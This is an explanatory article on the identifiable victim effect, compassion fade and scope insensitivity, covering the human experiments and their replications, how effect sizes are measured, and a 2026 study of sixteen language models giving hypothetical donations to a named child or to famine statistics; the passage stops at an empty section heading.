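# The identifiable victim effect and scope insensitivity in language models

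## What the two effects are and how they are measured

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more help to a specific, described person than to people who appear only as a statistic. Scope insensitivity is a separate tendency for valuations to change little, or not at all, when the number of people or the amount of good at stake changes greatly. Both ideas come from research on human judgement. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1968 about how differently people treat a known life and a statistical one, and psychologists later tested this difference in experiments. Large language models learn from text that people wrote, including charity appeals, and researchers have begun to run the same experiments on them.

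Many of these experiments are based on one pair of appeals. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) took both from the website of the charity Save the Children and showed one or the other to people who had just earned five dollars for filling in a survey. One appeal described Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who was desperately poor and faced severe hunger or even starvation. It included her photograph and a promise that a gift would change her life for the better. The other listed facts about food shortages: more than three million children affected in Malawi, three million Zambians facing hunger, four million Angolans who had fled their homes, and more than 11 million Ethiopians in need of food aid.

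A reader may give more to Rokia because she has a name and a face, or because she is one person and the others are some 21 million. The two appeals differ in both respects, and in others such as the country and the photograph. Slovic (2023), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, an essay first published in 2007, also notes that gifts made in response to Rokia's story were earmarked for her, while gifts to the statistical appeal were not earmarked. To test clearly whether identity or number matters, an experiment must vary one and hold the other fixed.

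### The effects and their names

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, isolated the effect of identity from that of information about the victim. In one of their experiments, people read a request to help build a house for a needy family. Half read that the family "has been selected" and half that it "will be selected". Both versions involved one family and gave no other information about it, so any difference in giving must come from whether a particular family had already been chosen. Most later studies use a much stronger treatment that combines a name, age, picture and life story, and they cannot show which of these details causes the effect.

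Identity and number can also interact. In Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The “Identified Victim” Effect*, the appeal concerned either one sick child or eight, and either identified the children or did not, which makes four versions. The singularity effect is the finding that identification raises giving for a single victim but not for a group. In terms of average gifts, it means that

(identified child − unidentified child) > (identified group − unidentified group),

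with the right-hand side near zero. Some writers use the name more loosely, for any preference for one victim over several. That is a different claim, since a donor could favour one child over eight whether or not anybody named them.

The remaining terms concern the number of victims. Compassion fade is a fall in sympathy or giving as that number rises. It can begin with the second victim, and Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026), in *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, apply the term to the step from one person in need to two. Psychic numbing is the weakening of emotional response as the number grows. The psychiatrist Robert Lifton coined the phrase to describe how rescue workers in Hiroshima shut off their feelings so they could function after the bomb, and Slovic extended it to the public's indifference to mass killing. Scope insensitivity means that valuation stays roughly the same as the number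 grows, and it doesn't require a fall in valuation or any emotion. In a survey about migrating birds drowning in uncovered oil ponds, for example, willingness to pay (the most a person would pay for a benefit) hardly changed between 2,000 birds and 200,000.

Psychophysical numbing is the tendency to value saving a fixed number of lives less when more lives are at risk in total. It differs from the other effects because the number of people saved does not change. Preventing ten deaths seems like a great deal in a village of 200, but in a country of many millions it seems like what Small and colleagues call a "drop in the bucket".

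Researchers often mix up these names. *From Statistics to Individuals* (2026), a paper on data visualisation, treats compassion fade and "scope neglect" as two labels for one phenomenon. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) criticise scholars for confounding the effects, but then use "compassion fade" and "scope insensitivity" interchangeably. Raiyan's *Narrative over Numbers* (2026), the largest study of these effects in language models, includes an experiment that raises the number of victims from one to three million without fixing how many a donation would save. The paper classifies this as a test of psychophysical numbing, but by the definitions above it tests compassion fade. The distinction matters because the two patterns, if they are mistakes, are different kinds of mistake.

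### The value of N lives

Let v(N) be the value that a person or model places on saving N lives, with v(1) = 1. The table gives five shapes v(N) could take. The exponents are only examples.

| Shape | Formula | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | N | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Power curve | N^0.5 | 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 |
| Logarithmic | 1 + log₁₀ N | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Flat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
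| Falling | N^−0.1 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

The proportional line follows from the belief that every life has equal value. Slovic also allows for a steeper curve, on which very large losses count more than proportionally because they threaten the survival of a whole community. The power curve comes from the study of the senses. In some experiments, perceived brightness grows with an exponent of about 0.5, so a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. Slovic suggests that concern for lives may grow in the same way. On that curve, the first life saved adds 1 to the total and the 88th adds about 0.05. On the logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase adds the same fixed amount, and the 88th life adds about 0.005. The flat line represents complete scope insensitivity. Slovic draws the falling curve without a formula, showing feeling as strongest at one victim, starting to decline at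 two and collapsing at some larger number.

A curve of this shape is enough to produce psychophysical numbing. Suppose a person's concern about a disaster equals √M, where M is the number of people it kills. Saving ten people when only ten are in danger reduces that concern by √10, or 3.16. Saving ten when 1,000 are in danger reduces it by √1,000 − √990, or 0.16, which is about a twentieth as much. A rival explanation is that people respond to the proportion saved, 100% in the first case and 1% in the second, because a percentage is easier to judge as good or poor than a bare number. Both explanations predict that people will value the second rescue less, so we can't tell which is right from that result alone.

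### Three standards

Whether any of these shapes is an error depends on the standard applied to the person or model. The weakest standard, which economists call dominance, is that saving more lives is never worth less than saving fewer. Kogut and Ritov (2005) appeal to this principle in *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*. Their donors read that a drug would cost 1.5 million shekels, about $300,000, and would save either one child or a group of eight. Since the price is the same, giving more towards the one child than towards the eight is hard to defend on any view of what lives are worth. Of the five shapes, only the falling curve violates dominance, and even the flat one satisfies it. A scope test applies much the same idea to cases where one good includes another, so protecting all the reptiles on a coast should be worth at least as much as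 protecting only its turtles.

Proportionality further requires that saving N lives be worth N times as much as saving one. Only the first row of the table meets this requirement. Many experiments could not detect proportionality even if it were present. On an answer scale from $0 to $5, for example, a respondent who gives $1 for one victim would have to give $10 for ten, which is above the maximum. This is a ceiling effect, the loss of information when answers are at the top of the scale.

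The best-use standard concerns money rather than lives. Small and colleagues describe it as spending each additional dollar where it will do the most good. Unlike proportionality, it does not require a donation to grow with the number of victims, because it depends only on how many people the next dollar helps. Suppose a donor with $1,000 can help in either of two epidemics. In one, 1,000 people are sick and treatment costs $10 per person; in the other, a million are sick and treatment costs $20 per person. The money would cure 100 people in the small epidemic or 50 in the large one, so the donor should give all of it to the small one.

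The size of the need matters in some cases. With the expensive drug, a single payment saves everybody or nobody, so it does more good when it saves eight children than when it saves one. Size also matters when the need is so small that the donor can help everyone and should give the rest of the money elsewhere. The usual donation experiment, with a few dollars and a famine, fits neither case. Raiyan's benchmark for a rational agent is a donation that rises linearly with the number of victims, or at least rises. The best-use standard doesn't require this for a gift of up to $5 towards hunger relief, so giving the same amount regardless of the number of victims may be sensible.

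A response that falls as the number of people in need grows is harder to justify. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* argues that knowing about people one cannot help should not discourage helping those one can. The same donation does as much good in a large crisis as in a small one, unless the donor has some reason to think that money goes less far in the large one.

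None of the three standards determines how much anyone should give in total. Small and colleagues note that there is no correct value of a life by which to judge that Rokia gets too much or the millions too little. They use "bias" to mean the inconsistency between the two amounts.

### Measuring the gap

Experiments use different currencies and scales, so researchers usually report the gap between two conditions as Cohen's d. This is the difference between the two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation, which measures the typical spread of answers within each condition. If four respondents give Rokia $2, $3, $3 and $4, and four others give the statistical appeal $1, $2, $2 and $3, the averages are $3 and $2. The standard deviation is $0.82 in each group, so d = 1 / 0.82 = 1.22. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A negative d here would mean that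 the statistical victims got more.

Because d is the gap divided by the spread, it can be very large when answers barely vary. If all four respondents had given Rokia exactly $3 and the other four had given exactly $2, the gap would still be one dollar, but the spread would be zero and d would be undefined. With a spread of ten cents, d would be 10. Language models often repeat themselves almost word for word, so a modest difference in dollars can produce a huge d, and both figures are worth checking.

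The results also depend on how the cases are presented. In separate evaluation, each respondent judges one case without seeing the others. In joint evaluation, each respondent sees the cases side by side, which sometimes reverses the order of preference.

### A language model as experimental subject

In human studies, separate evaluation requires different people for each condition, because someone who has read one appeal will remember it when reading the next. With a model, the researcher sends each prompt as a fresh conversation, and nothing carries over from the last one unless a memory feature is on. The same model can therefore answer both the Rokia appeal and the famine appeal without either answer influencing the other. Raiyan tested 16 models this way and collected 51,955 usable answers. A program filled in prompt templates, each model chose an amount from $0 to $5 and rated its own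 distress and sympathy on scales from 1 to 7, and a second program extracted the numbers from the replies. The ratings are text like the rest of the reply, and Raiyan treats them as proxies for behaviour, which seems right. These experiments therefore cannot measure psychic numbing in the strict sense, which is a change in feeling.

A model may answer the same question differently each time because it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment) and draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens, with lower temperatures favoring them more. Suppose a model at temperature 1 answers "$3" with probability 0.6 and "$5" with probability 0.4. At temperature 0.7, those probabilities become about 0.64 and 0.36. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so it answers "$3" in practically every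 run, which hides the 0.4 probability it gave "$5" at temperature 1. Raiyan ran each condition three times at temperature 0 and ten times at 0.7.

The kind of model matters too. A base model has learned only to continue text, so when asked for a donation it may produce more of the questionnaire instead of an amount. An instruction-tuned model was trained further to follow requests and please human raters. A reasoning model has learned to work through a problem at length before answering. Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version gives some idea of what the later training did, though the two may also differ in other ways.

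Results can also depend on accidents of wording, so Raiyan paraphrased each core prompt. But models can also miss changes in wording that matter. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that several older models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, matched human moral ratings on a known set of scenarios but hardly reacted when small rewordings changed the meaning. For example, they disapproved of traps for both cats and rats, while people judged the two differently. A model that agrees with people on a famous story may be following the familiar text, and its answers are evidence about the model, not a substitute for asking people.

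A thousand answers from one model to the same prompt are all draws from a single probability distribution, unlike answers from a thousand people with different histories. More draws estimate that distribution more precisely but don't show how another model would respond. If the true effect varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.8 in units of d, the average over 16 models has a standard error of at least 0.8 / √16 = 0.2, however many times each model answers. Raiyan therefore treats repeated runs as replicates rather than independent observations, and adds a check in which each model contributes one data point. The 16 models probably amount to fewer than 16 independent observations, because four are versions of Meta's LLaMA 3 and two come from DeepSeek, and related models share much of their training.

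## What people do, and which human findings have replicated

Schelling's 1968 essay described the death of a particular person as bringing "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe, responsibility and religion", most of which he thought vanished when the death was statistical. He offered no experimental evidence. In 1997, Karen Jenni and George Loewenstein examined four possible causes. An identifiable victim is more vivid, and is certain to suffer rather than merely at risk. The harm has usually already happened, so somebody may be to blame. The victim is also the only member of the reference group, so saving her saves one person out of one. Small and Loewenstein report that only the reference group explanation found strong support, which left it unclear whether identity matters in itself.

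In the laboratory half of Small and Loewenstein's 2003 paper, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University began with $10 in tokens. A draw of cards took the tokens away from half of them, and each student who kept the $10 could share it with one who had lost it. In one version the keeper drew the loser's number before deciding how much to give, and in the other immediately afterwards. Nobody learned whose number it was. Keepers gave $3.42 on average when they had already drawn a number and $2.12 when they hadn't, a d of about 0.6. Roughly the same share gave nothing in each version (15% and 19%), so the difference came mainly from how much the givers gave. Small and Loewenstein assigned whole sessions of ten students to one version or the other, which weakens the comparison because it rests on far fewer independent units than 76.

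In one field experiment, researchers asked 234 people at Pittsburgh's airport, shopping centres and other public places to help house a family. The request letter said either that a charity had already chosen the family or that it would choose one, and both versions described the same four candidate families. People gave $2.93 of their $5 when the charity had already chosen and $2.33 when it had not. The effect is small (d of about 0.26) and the evidence is borderline, since a gap this large would turn up about one time in twenty if the wording made no difference. The experiment is still the cleanest test in this literature of whether identity affects giving.

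### Rokia, the warning and the arithmetic

The Rokia experiments changed much more than one verb, and the gap in donations was larger. Small and colleagues approached 121 people sitting alone in a student centre in Pennsylvania. Half first read a short warning that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics, with the example of "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a Texas well and drew over $700,000 in donations. Among those who weren't warned, people who read about Rokia gave an average of $2.83 of their $5, and people who read famine statistics gave $1.17 (a d of about 0.9). The warning nearly closed this gap by lowering the average gift to Rokia to $1.36, while the average gift to the statistical victims stayed about the same, at $1.26.

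Readers may have taken "more" in the warning to mean "too much" and given less to please the experimenter. To test this, Small and colleagues warned another 99 people, but told half of them instead that people react less strongly to statistics. Average gifts in the four groups ranged from $1.00 to $1.43, with no significant differences. A third experiment gave 159 people no warning and showed them Rokia's story, the famine statistics, or both. Average gifts were $2.38 for the story alone, $1.43 for both, and $1.14 for the statistics alone.

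In the fourth experiment, some of the 165 participants solved five arithmetic problems before seeing an appeal, such as how far an object moving at five feet per minute travels in 360 seconds. The others wrote down one word for what they felt on hearing words like "baby". Rokia received $1.19 after the arithmetic and $2.34 after the feelings task, while the statistical victims received about $1.50 either way. No group skipped both tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether arithmetic lowered gifts to Rokia or feeling raised them. Comparison with the earlier experiments suggests that arithmetic lowered them, since people who did neither task had given Rokia $2.38 and $2.83.

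Small and colleagues concluded that Rokia's story evokes sympathy, and that deliberate thought suppresses this sympathy without creating any for the millions in need. Their participants' ratings support this only weakly. In the first experiment, scores on a five-question measure of feelings did not differ significantly between the two appeals, or between readers who were warned and those who weren't. Feelings did correlate more closely with donations among unwarned readers of Rokia's story (0.55, against 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups), but with about 30 people in each group, differences of that size often arise by chance.

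Kogut and Ritov's experiment varied both whether sick children were identified and whether there was one child or eight. In the version that later researchers repeated, 112 students at the Hebrew University said how much they would give but did not pay. Identifying the child or children raised the average from 36 to 53 shekels for the single child and lowered it from 45 to 30 for the group of eight. Much of the singularity effect in this sample therefore comes from the fall for the group, which was not significant by itself. The amounts also varied widely, with standard deviations for the single child (59 and 70 shekels) larger than the averages. Majumder and colleagues list the gain for the single child as d = 0.62, but the raw averages and standard deviations imply only about 0.26. The larger figure probably comes from an analysis of logarithms, which reduces the weight of a few very large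 amounts. Another experiment, in which people gave real money, had a similar result.

### From one child to two, and from 11,000 refugees to 250,000

Kogut and Ritov compared one child with eight, so their study did not show at what number of children giving starts to fall. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) tested this with Swedish students in *Compassion Fade*, using Rokia and a nine-year-old boy named Moussa in their first two experiments. The table shows the average gift in Swedish crowns when the children were unrelated.

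| People | Money | One child | Two children | Eight children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 208 | Hypothetical | 37.7 | 26.3 | not tested |
| 168 | Real | 24.5 | 21.5 | not tested |
| 107 | Real | 24.9 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| 131 | Hypothetical | 31.8 | 25.9 | 20.0 |

Adding a second child to the appeal lowered the average gift in every row, but by much less when people gave real money. The average gift fell by 30% and 19% in the experiments with hypothetical gifts, and by 12% and 6% in those with real ones. The 12% drop is significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.

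In the experiment with 107 students, each person saw all three group sizes in separate blocks while electrodes measured activity in the cheek muscle used to smile. That activity was highest for one child and dropped sharply at two. Activity in a muscle linked to negative feeling showed no significant trend. Västfjäll and colleagues take this to mean that giving falls because the pleasant feeling of helping fades, not because large numbers are upsetting. The last experiment in the table also had versions that showed the two or eight children as one family in a single photograph. Those families received 32.9 and 32.1 crowns, about as much as the single child. However, this experiment had only about 26 people in each of its five groups, so it could detect only large differences.

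Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, ran three experiments on psychophysical numbing. In the first, 54 students imagined they were officials of a small country. They compared programmes for roads or jobs at home with a programme that would save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera in a camp of either 11,000 or 250,000 people. On a scale from −6 to 6, where positive numbers favour the refugees, the small-camp programme averaged 0.45 and the large-camp programme −0.20. When asked directly at the end, 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 14% preferred the larger one, and 42% had no preference.

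The second experiment dropped the domestic programmes. Another 162 students rated, one page at a time, the benefit of sending a plane whose purifier could keep about 1,500 people alive each day. They rated it 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones, and would have sent the plane 93% and 59% of the time, respectively. Only 60% of them understood that the plane would save about as many people in either camp. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues excluded the 17% who thought it would save more in the small camp, since those people had a good reason to prefer sending it there. They kept the 23% who thought it would save more in the large camp, which if anything would make the effect look smaller.

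In the third experiment, 165 students imagined heading a charitable foundation and gave the minimum number of lives a treatment must save each year to deserve $10 million. They answered for three diseases, which killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year. About two thirds of the students raised their minimum as the death toll rose, with median answers of 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. Those answers imply that a life is worth about $1,100 for the disease with the fewest deaths and $100 for the one with the most. Another 28% gave the same minimum for all three diseases, with a median of 100 lives, or $100,000 a life. The pattern weakened when the same students ranked three treatments after reading how many lives each would save. Most then gave the top rank to the treatment that would save the most people.

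### The birds and the scope test

The most widely cited figures on insensitivity to number come from the survey about birds and oil ponds that William Desvousges and colleagues ran in the early 1990s. Separate groups of Americans said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. A hundredfold increase in birds raised the average by a tenth, while even the logarithmic curve in the earlier table of shapes would have raised it to about $117.

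Exxon paid for the bird study as part of a legal fight. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, the parties disputed whether a court could use surveys to put a price on damage to nature. The economist Richard Carson, who became a leading defender of such surveys, had helped estimate the damage for the State of Alaska. In a 1997 review, Carson listed more than thirty studies in which people would pay significantly more for a larger good. The defenders blamed the bird result on poor design. The interviewers had stopped people in shopping malls, and the questionnaire described the three numbers of birds as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the population, so anyone who noticed the percentages saw three small losses.

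But a survey can pass a scope test even if its answers differ only slightly. With a large enough sample, the difference between $80 and $88 would be statistically significant. In 1993, a panel of economists under Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow advised the US government that a survey is unreliable if its answers respond inadequately to the size of the damage. Members of the panel later explained that they had meant a plausible response, not just a detectable one. Researchers have not agreed on how large a plausible response would be. Answers might reasonably rise less than in proportion to the damage, because people may value the first thousand birds more than the hundredth thousand, have limited budgets, and may doubt that a very large programme would work.

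The economist Peter Diamond proposed a stricter check, the adding-up test, which avoids some of these problems. Suppose people would pay $30 to clean one lake and, with that lake already clean, another $25 to clean a second. Apart from a small allowance for the money already spent, they should pay about $55 to clean both. If a survey finds $35 for both lakes, it passes the scope test, because $35 is more than $30, but it fails the adding-up test badly. Desvousges and his co-authors have since argued for this standard because most of the surveys that support the defenders were never tested this way. Their limited point is sound, but in making it they also concede that people usually do pay something more for more, so the bird figures are an extreme case and a poor summary of how people answer such surveys.

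### What happened when others repeated the studies

*Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, which predates most of the replications, called compassion fade "robust". Studies with larger samples have since weakened much of the evidence. In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 effects from 22 experiments on identified victims and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identification and helping (a d of about 0.10). According to Majumder and colleagues, the three of these studies with the most statistical power had effects close to zero, including a correlation of 0.004 among 12,802 people.

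The original experiments would have had little chance of detecting an effect of 0.10. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 1,570 people in each of two groups. The first Rokia experiment had roughly 30 in each, and at that size only effects above about 0.7 are likely to reach significance. If journals mostly print significant results, the small studies they print will report effects that are far too large.

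Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data in 2023 with a method that allows for this bias. Their estimate of the correlation fell to 0.002, and the data were about 15 times as likely under no effect as under some effect. *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a post on the statistics blog Replication Index, argues that the method pulls estimates towards zero. The method averages over models, some of which fix the effect at exactly zero. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, a factor of 15 puts about 94% of the weight on zero, so the average can be 0.002 even though the models that allow an effect put it at about 0.03. The objection is fair, but even a correlation of 0.03 corresponds to a d of only 0.06.

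The same three researchers also repeated the Rokia experiment with hypothetical donations. FORRT, an organisation that promotes open research practices, lists theirs as the only attempt to repeat the study by Small and colleagues in its register of replications, and classes it as failed. Whether people read about Rokia or the statistics accounted for 0.0% of the variation in giving, with an upper limit of 0.3%. People showed no preference for Rokia even without the warning, so the replication could not show whether the warning removes that preference.

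That might be because the money was imaginary, or because something in the original appeals other than the victim caused the gap. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, note that several differences besides the photograph could also explain it, since only Rokia's appeal told a story, focused solely on a child and explained how the money would help. They wrote nearly identical appeals that either named Rokia or referred to girls across Kenya. Their 1,085 American participants saw the text with a photograph of a child, a map or no picture, and said how much of a $50 prize they would give away if they won it. Neither the number of victims nor the picture significantly changed the amount. An earlier experiment with 924 people compared one single mother, five single mothers, millions of them, and one shown alongside the statistics, and also found no significant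 difference.

Hart and colleagues point out that sharing a prize one may never win is not the same as giving away cash one already has. They also cite a field study by Lesner and Rasmussen, who sent real fundraising letters and found no difference between those that described an identifiable victim and those that gave statistics. The difference between a possible prize and actual cash cannot explain the failure to replicate Kogut and Ritov's experiment, because the original was hypothetical too.

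Majumder and colleagues repeated the original study in 2019 with 2,003 Americans recruited online, and published the results in 2024. After exclusions, 930 people were in the four groups that matched the original design, and the rest read about children described as American or Russian. The drug now cost $500,000, and people chose an amount from $0 to $5. On average, they would give $2.75 to one identified child, $2.85 to one unidentified child, $2.72 to eight identified children and $2.70 to eight unidentified children. The researchers found no effect of identity or number, and no singularity effect.

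The main reason for caution is the replication's $5 limit. The original question was open-ended, and in one version of the replication about 36% of people chose the maximum, so a ceiling effect may have hidden some differences. But the same scale still showed people giving less to identified Russian children than to identified American ones (d = 0.24), so it should also have shown a singularity effect of the size first reported.

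Whether psychophysical numbing replicates depends on how the experimenter asks. In *Numbing or sensitization*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated the first two experiments by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues in five rounds with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The experiment with the water planes replicated both times. Camp size accounted for 62% and 24% of the variation left after setting aside other factors (partial eta squared), against 55% in the original. The experiment with the domestic programmes came out reversed all three times, with people favouring the rescue in the larger camp. The possible reasons Ziano and colleagues discuss include the comparison procedure and people's wish to put their own country first.

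### Meta-analyses of compassion fade, and ways to make people respond to number

On average, published studies still find compassion fade. *Helping one or helping many* (Butts, Lunt and colleagues, 2019) combined 95 samples totalling 13,259 people and found that people say they would help larger groups of victims less, and do help them less. With larger groups, people also expected to feel less good about helping and thought their help would achieve less, but group size had no significant effect on empathic concern. This fits the smile-muscle result, but not the popular idea that people care less about each victim when there are many. However, publication bias in the studies also biases their average, as the history of Lee and Feeley's figure shows.

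Some later studies find the opposite of compassion fade. Among the mixed findings Majumder and colleagues compiled, one study found more compassion for eight children than for one, another found that three adults attracted more help than one, and a third found that people gave a larger proportion of their money when more children were affected. Västfjäll himself co-authored a 2021 paper in which identifying victims had no main effect on any measure across three experiments with 1,508 people. Meier argues in *Compassion for all* that real online donations also contradict compassion fade.

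One technique, unit asking, does seem to make people respond to the number of victims. A fundraiser first asks what a donor would give to help one child, then what they would give to help the whole group. The first answer sets an amount per child, and the second tends to be higher than it would be if the first question hadn't been asked. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024) reports that asking the first question significantly affected how much people were willing to donate in every experiment that tested it on donations. Adding a picture or description of a child had no such effect in three of the experiments, although it did strengthen people's emotions. In another, a personal letter from parents to a child who had died of cancer moved readers more than a description of the hospital's work did, but those who read the letter offered less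 money.

The same paper also found significant compassion fade in its last experiment, so some recent work still finds the effect. But an appeal can move people more without raising more money, so any study that measures only feeling or only giving should be read with caution.

### Human figures to set beside a model's

Researchers usually quote the first published result, but for Rokia it is a poor benchmark. A model that favours her with a d of 0.9 would match one sample from a Pennsylvania campus, but its preference would be about nine times Lee and Feeley's average. The replications with hypothetical money are also a closer comparison, since a model has no money of its own. On that comparison, the human effect of naming a victim is a d between zero and 0.10. The effects of the warning and the arithmetic are no better established, because both are reductions in a preference for Rokia that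 has not appeared in larger samples.

The most dependable human finding is that people give about as much to one child as to eight or to many thousands when each person sees only one of these cases. Majumder and colleagues remark that this breaks the principle that larger problems deserve more resources. It is less certain that people give less to two children than to one, because that finding rests on small samples and on a meta-analysis of a literature with known problems. A model whose gifts stay level as the number of children rises is therefore at least as close to people as one whose gifts fall.

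Psychophysical numbing is a firm benchmark only for experiments like the water-plane one, in which people rate each rescue separately and can see how many are in danger. A model given the paired choices with roads and jobs at home should be compared with the reversed result. In surveys about nature, most people will pay more when they get more, so the $80, $78 and $88 for the birds should not be treated as typical of human judgement. How much more people ought to pay is still disputed. A scope test can therefore show whether a model's answers rise with the amount on offer, but there is not yet an agreed human measure for judging whether they rise too little or too much.

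## Sixteen models asked to give to a named child or to millions

Naming a victim seems to change people's hypothetical gifts very little (d between zero and 0.10). In April 2026, Raiyan reported a larger effect in language models after running ten experiments on 16 models from nine developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek. In the first experiment, the models gave an average of $4.06 out of an imaginary $5 to a named child and $3.79 to millions of people described by statistics (d = 0.223). In the abstract, Raiyan describes this as about twice the human effect.

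The gap is only 27 cents, and it is less certain than would be expected from a study with 51,955 answers. Some models gave more to the statistical victims, others gave the maximum to everybody, and the published tables are not entirely consistent.

### What the models read

The first seven experiments use the famine appeals from Small and colleagues, and the last three use a medical setting based on Kogut and Ritov's sick children. In Experiment 1, the basic comparison, the prompt begins "You have just earned $5.00 for completing a survey" and offers the model the chance to give some of the money to Save the Children. The model then reads either a version of the famine statistics or a version of Rokia's story, sometimes with a different child. It chooses a whole number of dollars from $0 to $5, answers five questions on a scale from 1 to 5, and briefly explains its choices.

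The required format puts the amount first and the explanation last, so a model that does no reasoning beforehand chooses its gift before explaining it. But it reads the five questions before choosing, and these ask how touched it felt and whether it has a moral responsibility to help. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports that human donors gave more when they rated their feelings before donating. If models respond the same way, the questions could raise gifts to both kinds of victim and push them towards the $5 limit.

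Experiment 1 also varies the model's role. The model either has no assigned role, is a participant in a behavioural economics study who should "answer naturally and honestly as a person would", or is an advisor helping someone decide how much to donate. Raiyan combined these roles with three questions: how much of its $5 the model would donate, how much a typical person should donate, and how much the model would advise someone else to donate.

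A model that favours Rokia while playing a participant may only be predicting what people do. A model that favours her while playing an advisor is making a recommendation, which is closer to how people use these systems. Raiyan does not report results separately by persona or question, so the $4.06 and $3.79 figures mix prediction with advice. The differences could be large. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) reran five classic psychology experiments on models and found that a one-sentence persona could eliminate, weaken or reverse an effect. Raiyan's other nine experiments used only the participant persona and the first-person question, so they mainly measure how models answer when told to respond as a person would.

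### Dollars beside d

The table shows 11 of the 16 models in Experiment 1. A positive gap means that the named child received more.

| Model | Named child | Statistics | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | $4.36 | $3.18 | $1.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | $4.72 | $3.12 | $1.60 | 1.55 |
| LLaMA 3 70B Instruct (Meta) | $5.00 | $4.01 | $0.99 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | $5.00 | $4.13 | $0.87 | 1.00 |
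| LLaMA 3 70B Base (Meta) | $3.11 | $2.25 | $0.86 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | $4.29 | $3.89 | $0.40 | 0.40 |
| Granite 3.3 8B (IBM) | $5.00 | $4.90 | $0.10 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 | undefined |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | $2.95 | $3.00 | −$0.05 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | $2.80 | $3.10 | −$0.30 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | $3.27 | $3.95 | −$0.68 | −0.85 |

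Nine of the 16 models gave more to the named child and five gave more to the statistical victims. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and LLaMA 3 8B Instruct, gave $5 every time.

Ranking the models by d gives a different order from ranking them by the gap in dollars. Gemini 3.1 Pro and LLaMA 3 70B Base have almost the same gap, 87 and 86 cents, but Gemini's d is 1.00 and the base model's is 0.47, because the base model's answers vary about twice as much (an implied standard deviation of $1.83 against $0.87). Anyone reading only the d column would conclude that Gemini favours the named child twice as strongly.

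Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of a misleading d. Raiyan groups it with models that "systematically allocate more to statistical victims", based on a five-cent gap. The published figures are consistent with Claude giving $3 in all but about three of some 130 answers, and giving a named child $2 in those three. The entire difference comes from answers at temperature 0. At 0.7, Claude gave an average of $3.00 to both the named child and the statistical victims. Because a model's answers hardly vary at temperature 0, three identical answers to the same prompt are little more informative than one, and they are very weak evidence of a considered preference for the greater number.

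Some arithmetic shows how d behaves in such cases. Suppose a model answers each appeal 15 times. It gives the same amount every time except in three of its answers about named children, which differ by x dollars. The gap between the averages is then x/5. The standard deviation is about 0.41x for the named children and zero for the statistics, or 0.29x when pooled, so

d = 0.20x / 0.29x ≈ 0.68,

whether x is two dollars or one cent. Four models have a d of exactly 0.683 or −0.683 at temperature 0. For three of them the gap is 40 cents, and for Claude it is 20.

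The $5 limit can also hide a preference. A model that would have given Rokia $20 and the famine appeal $6 would answer $5 to both, just like a model with no preference. The main table lists a d of 0.00 for the two models that always gave $5, but d is undefined when the answers don't vary. Raiyan rightly says that these answers reveal no preference either way. Leaving the two models out raises the pooled d from 0.223 to 0.265.

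Three more models, LLaMA 3 70B Instruct, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Granite, gave the named child an average of $5.00, the most allowed. They might have given more without the limit, so their dollar gaps are minimums. Their values of d are harder to interpret because the limit also removes all the spread in donations to the named child, which can make d too large.

The estimates at both ends of the range are also unreliable. Kimi K2.5's d of 1.56 rests on 35 answers, while most models supplied 130, and at temperature 0 its gap was only 17 cents. GPT-5.2, at the other end, favoured the named child by 40 cents at temperature 0 and the statistical victims by a dollar at temperature 0.7. GPT-OSS-120B shifted the opposite way, from a d of −0.39 to 2.64. Raiyan suggests that GPT-5.2's training pulled it towards both helpfulness and utilitarian fairness, and that temperature determines which prevails.

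### Problems in the tables

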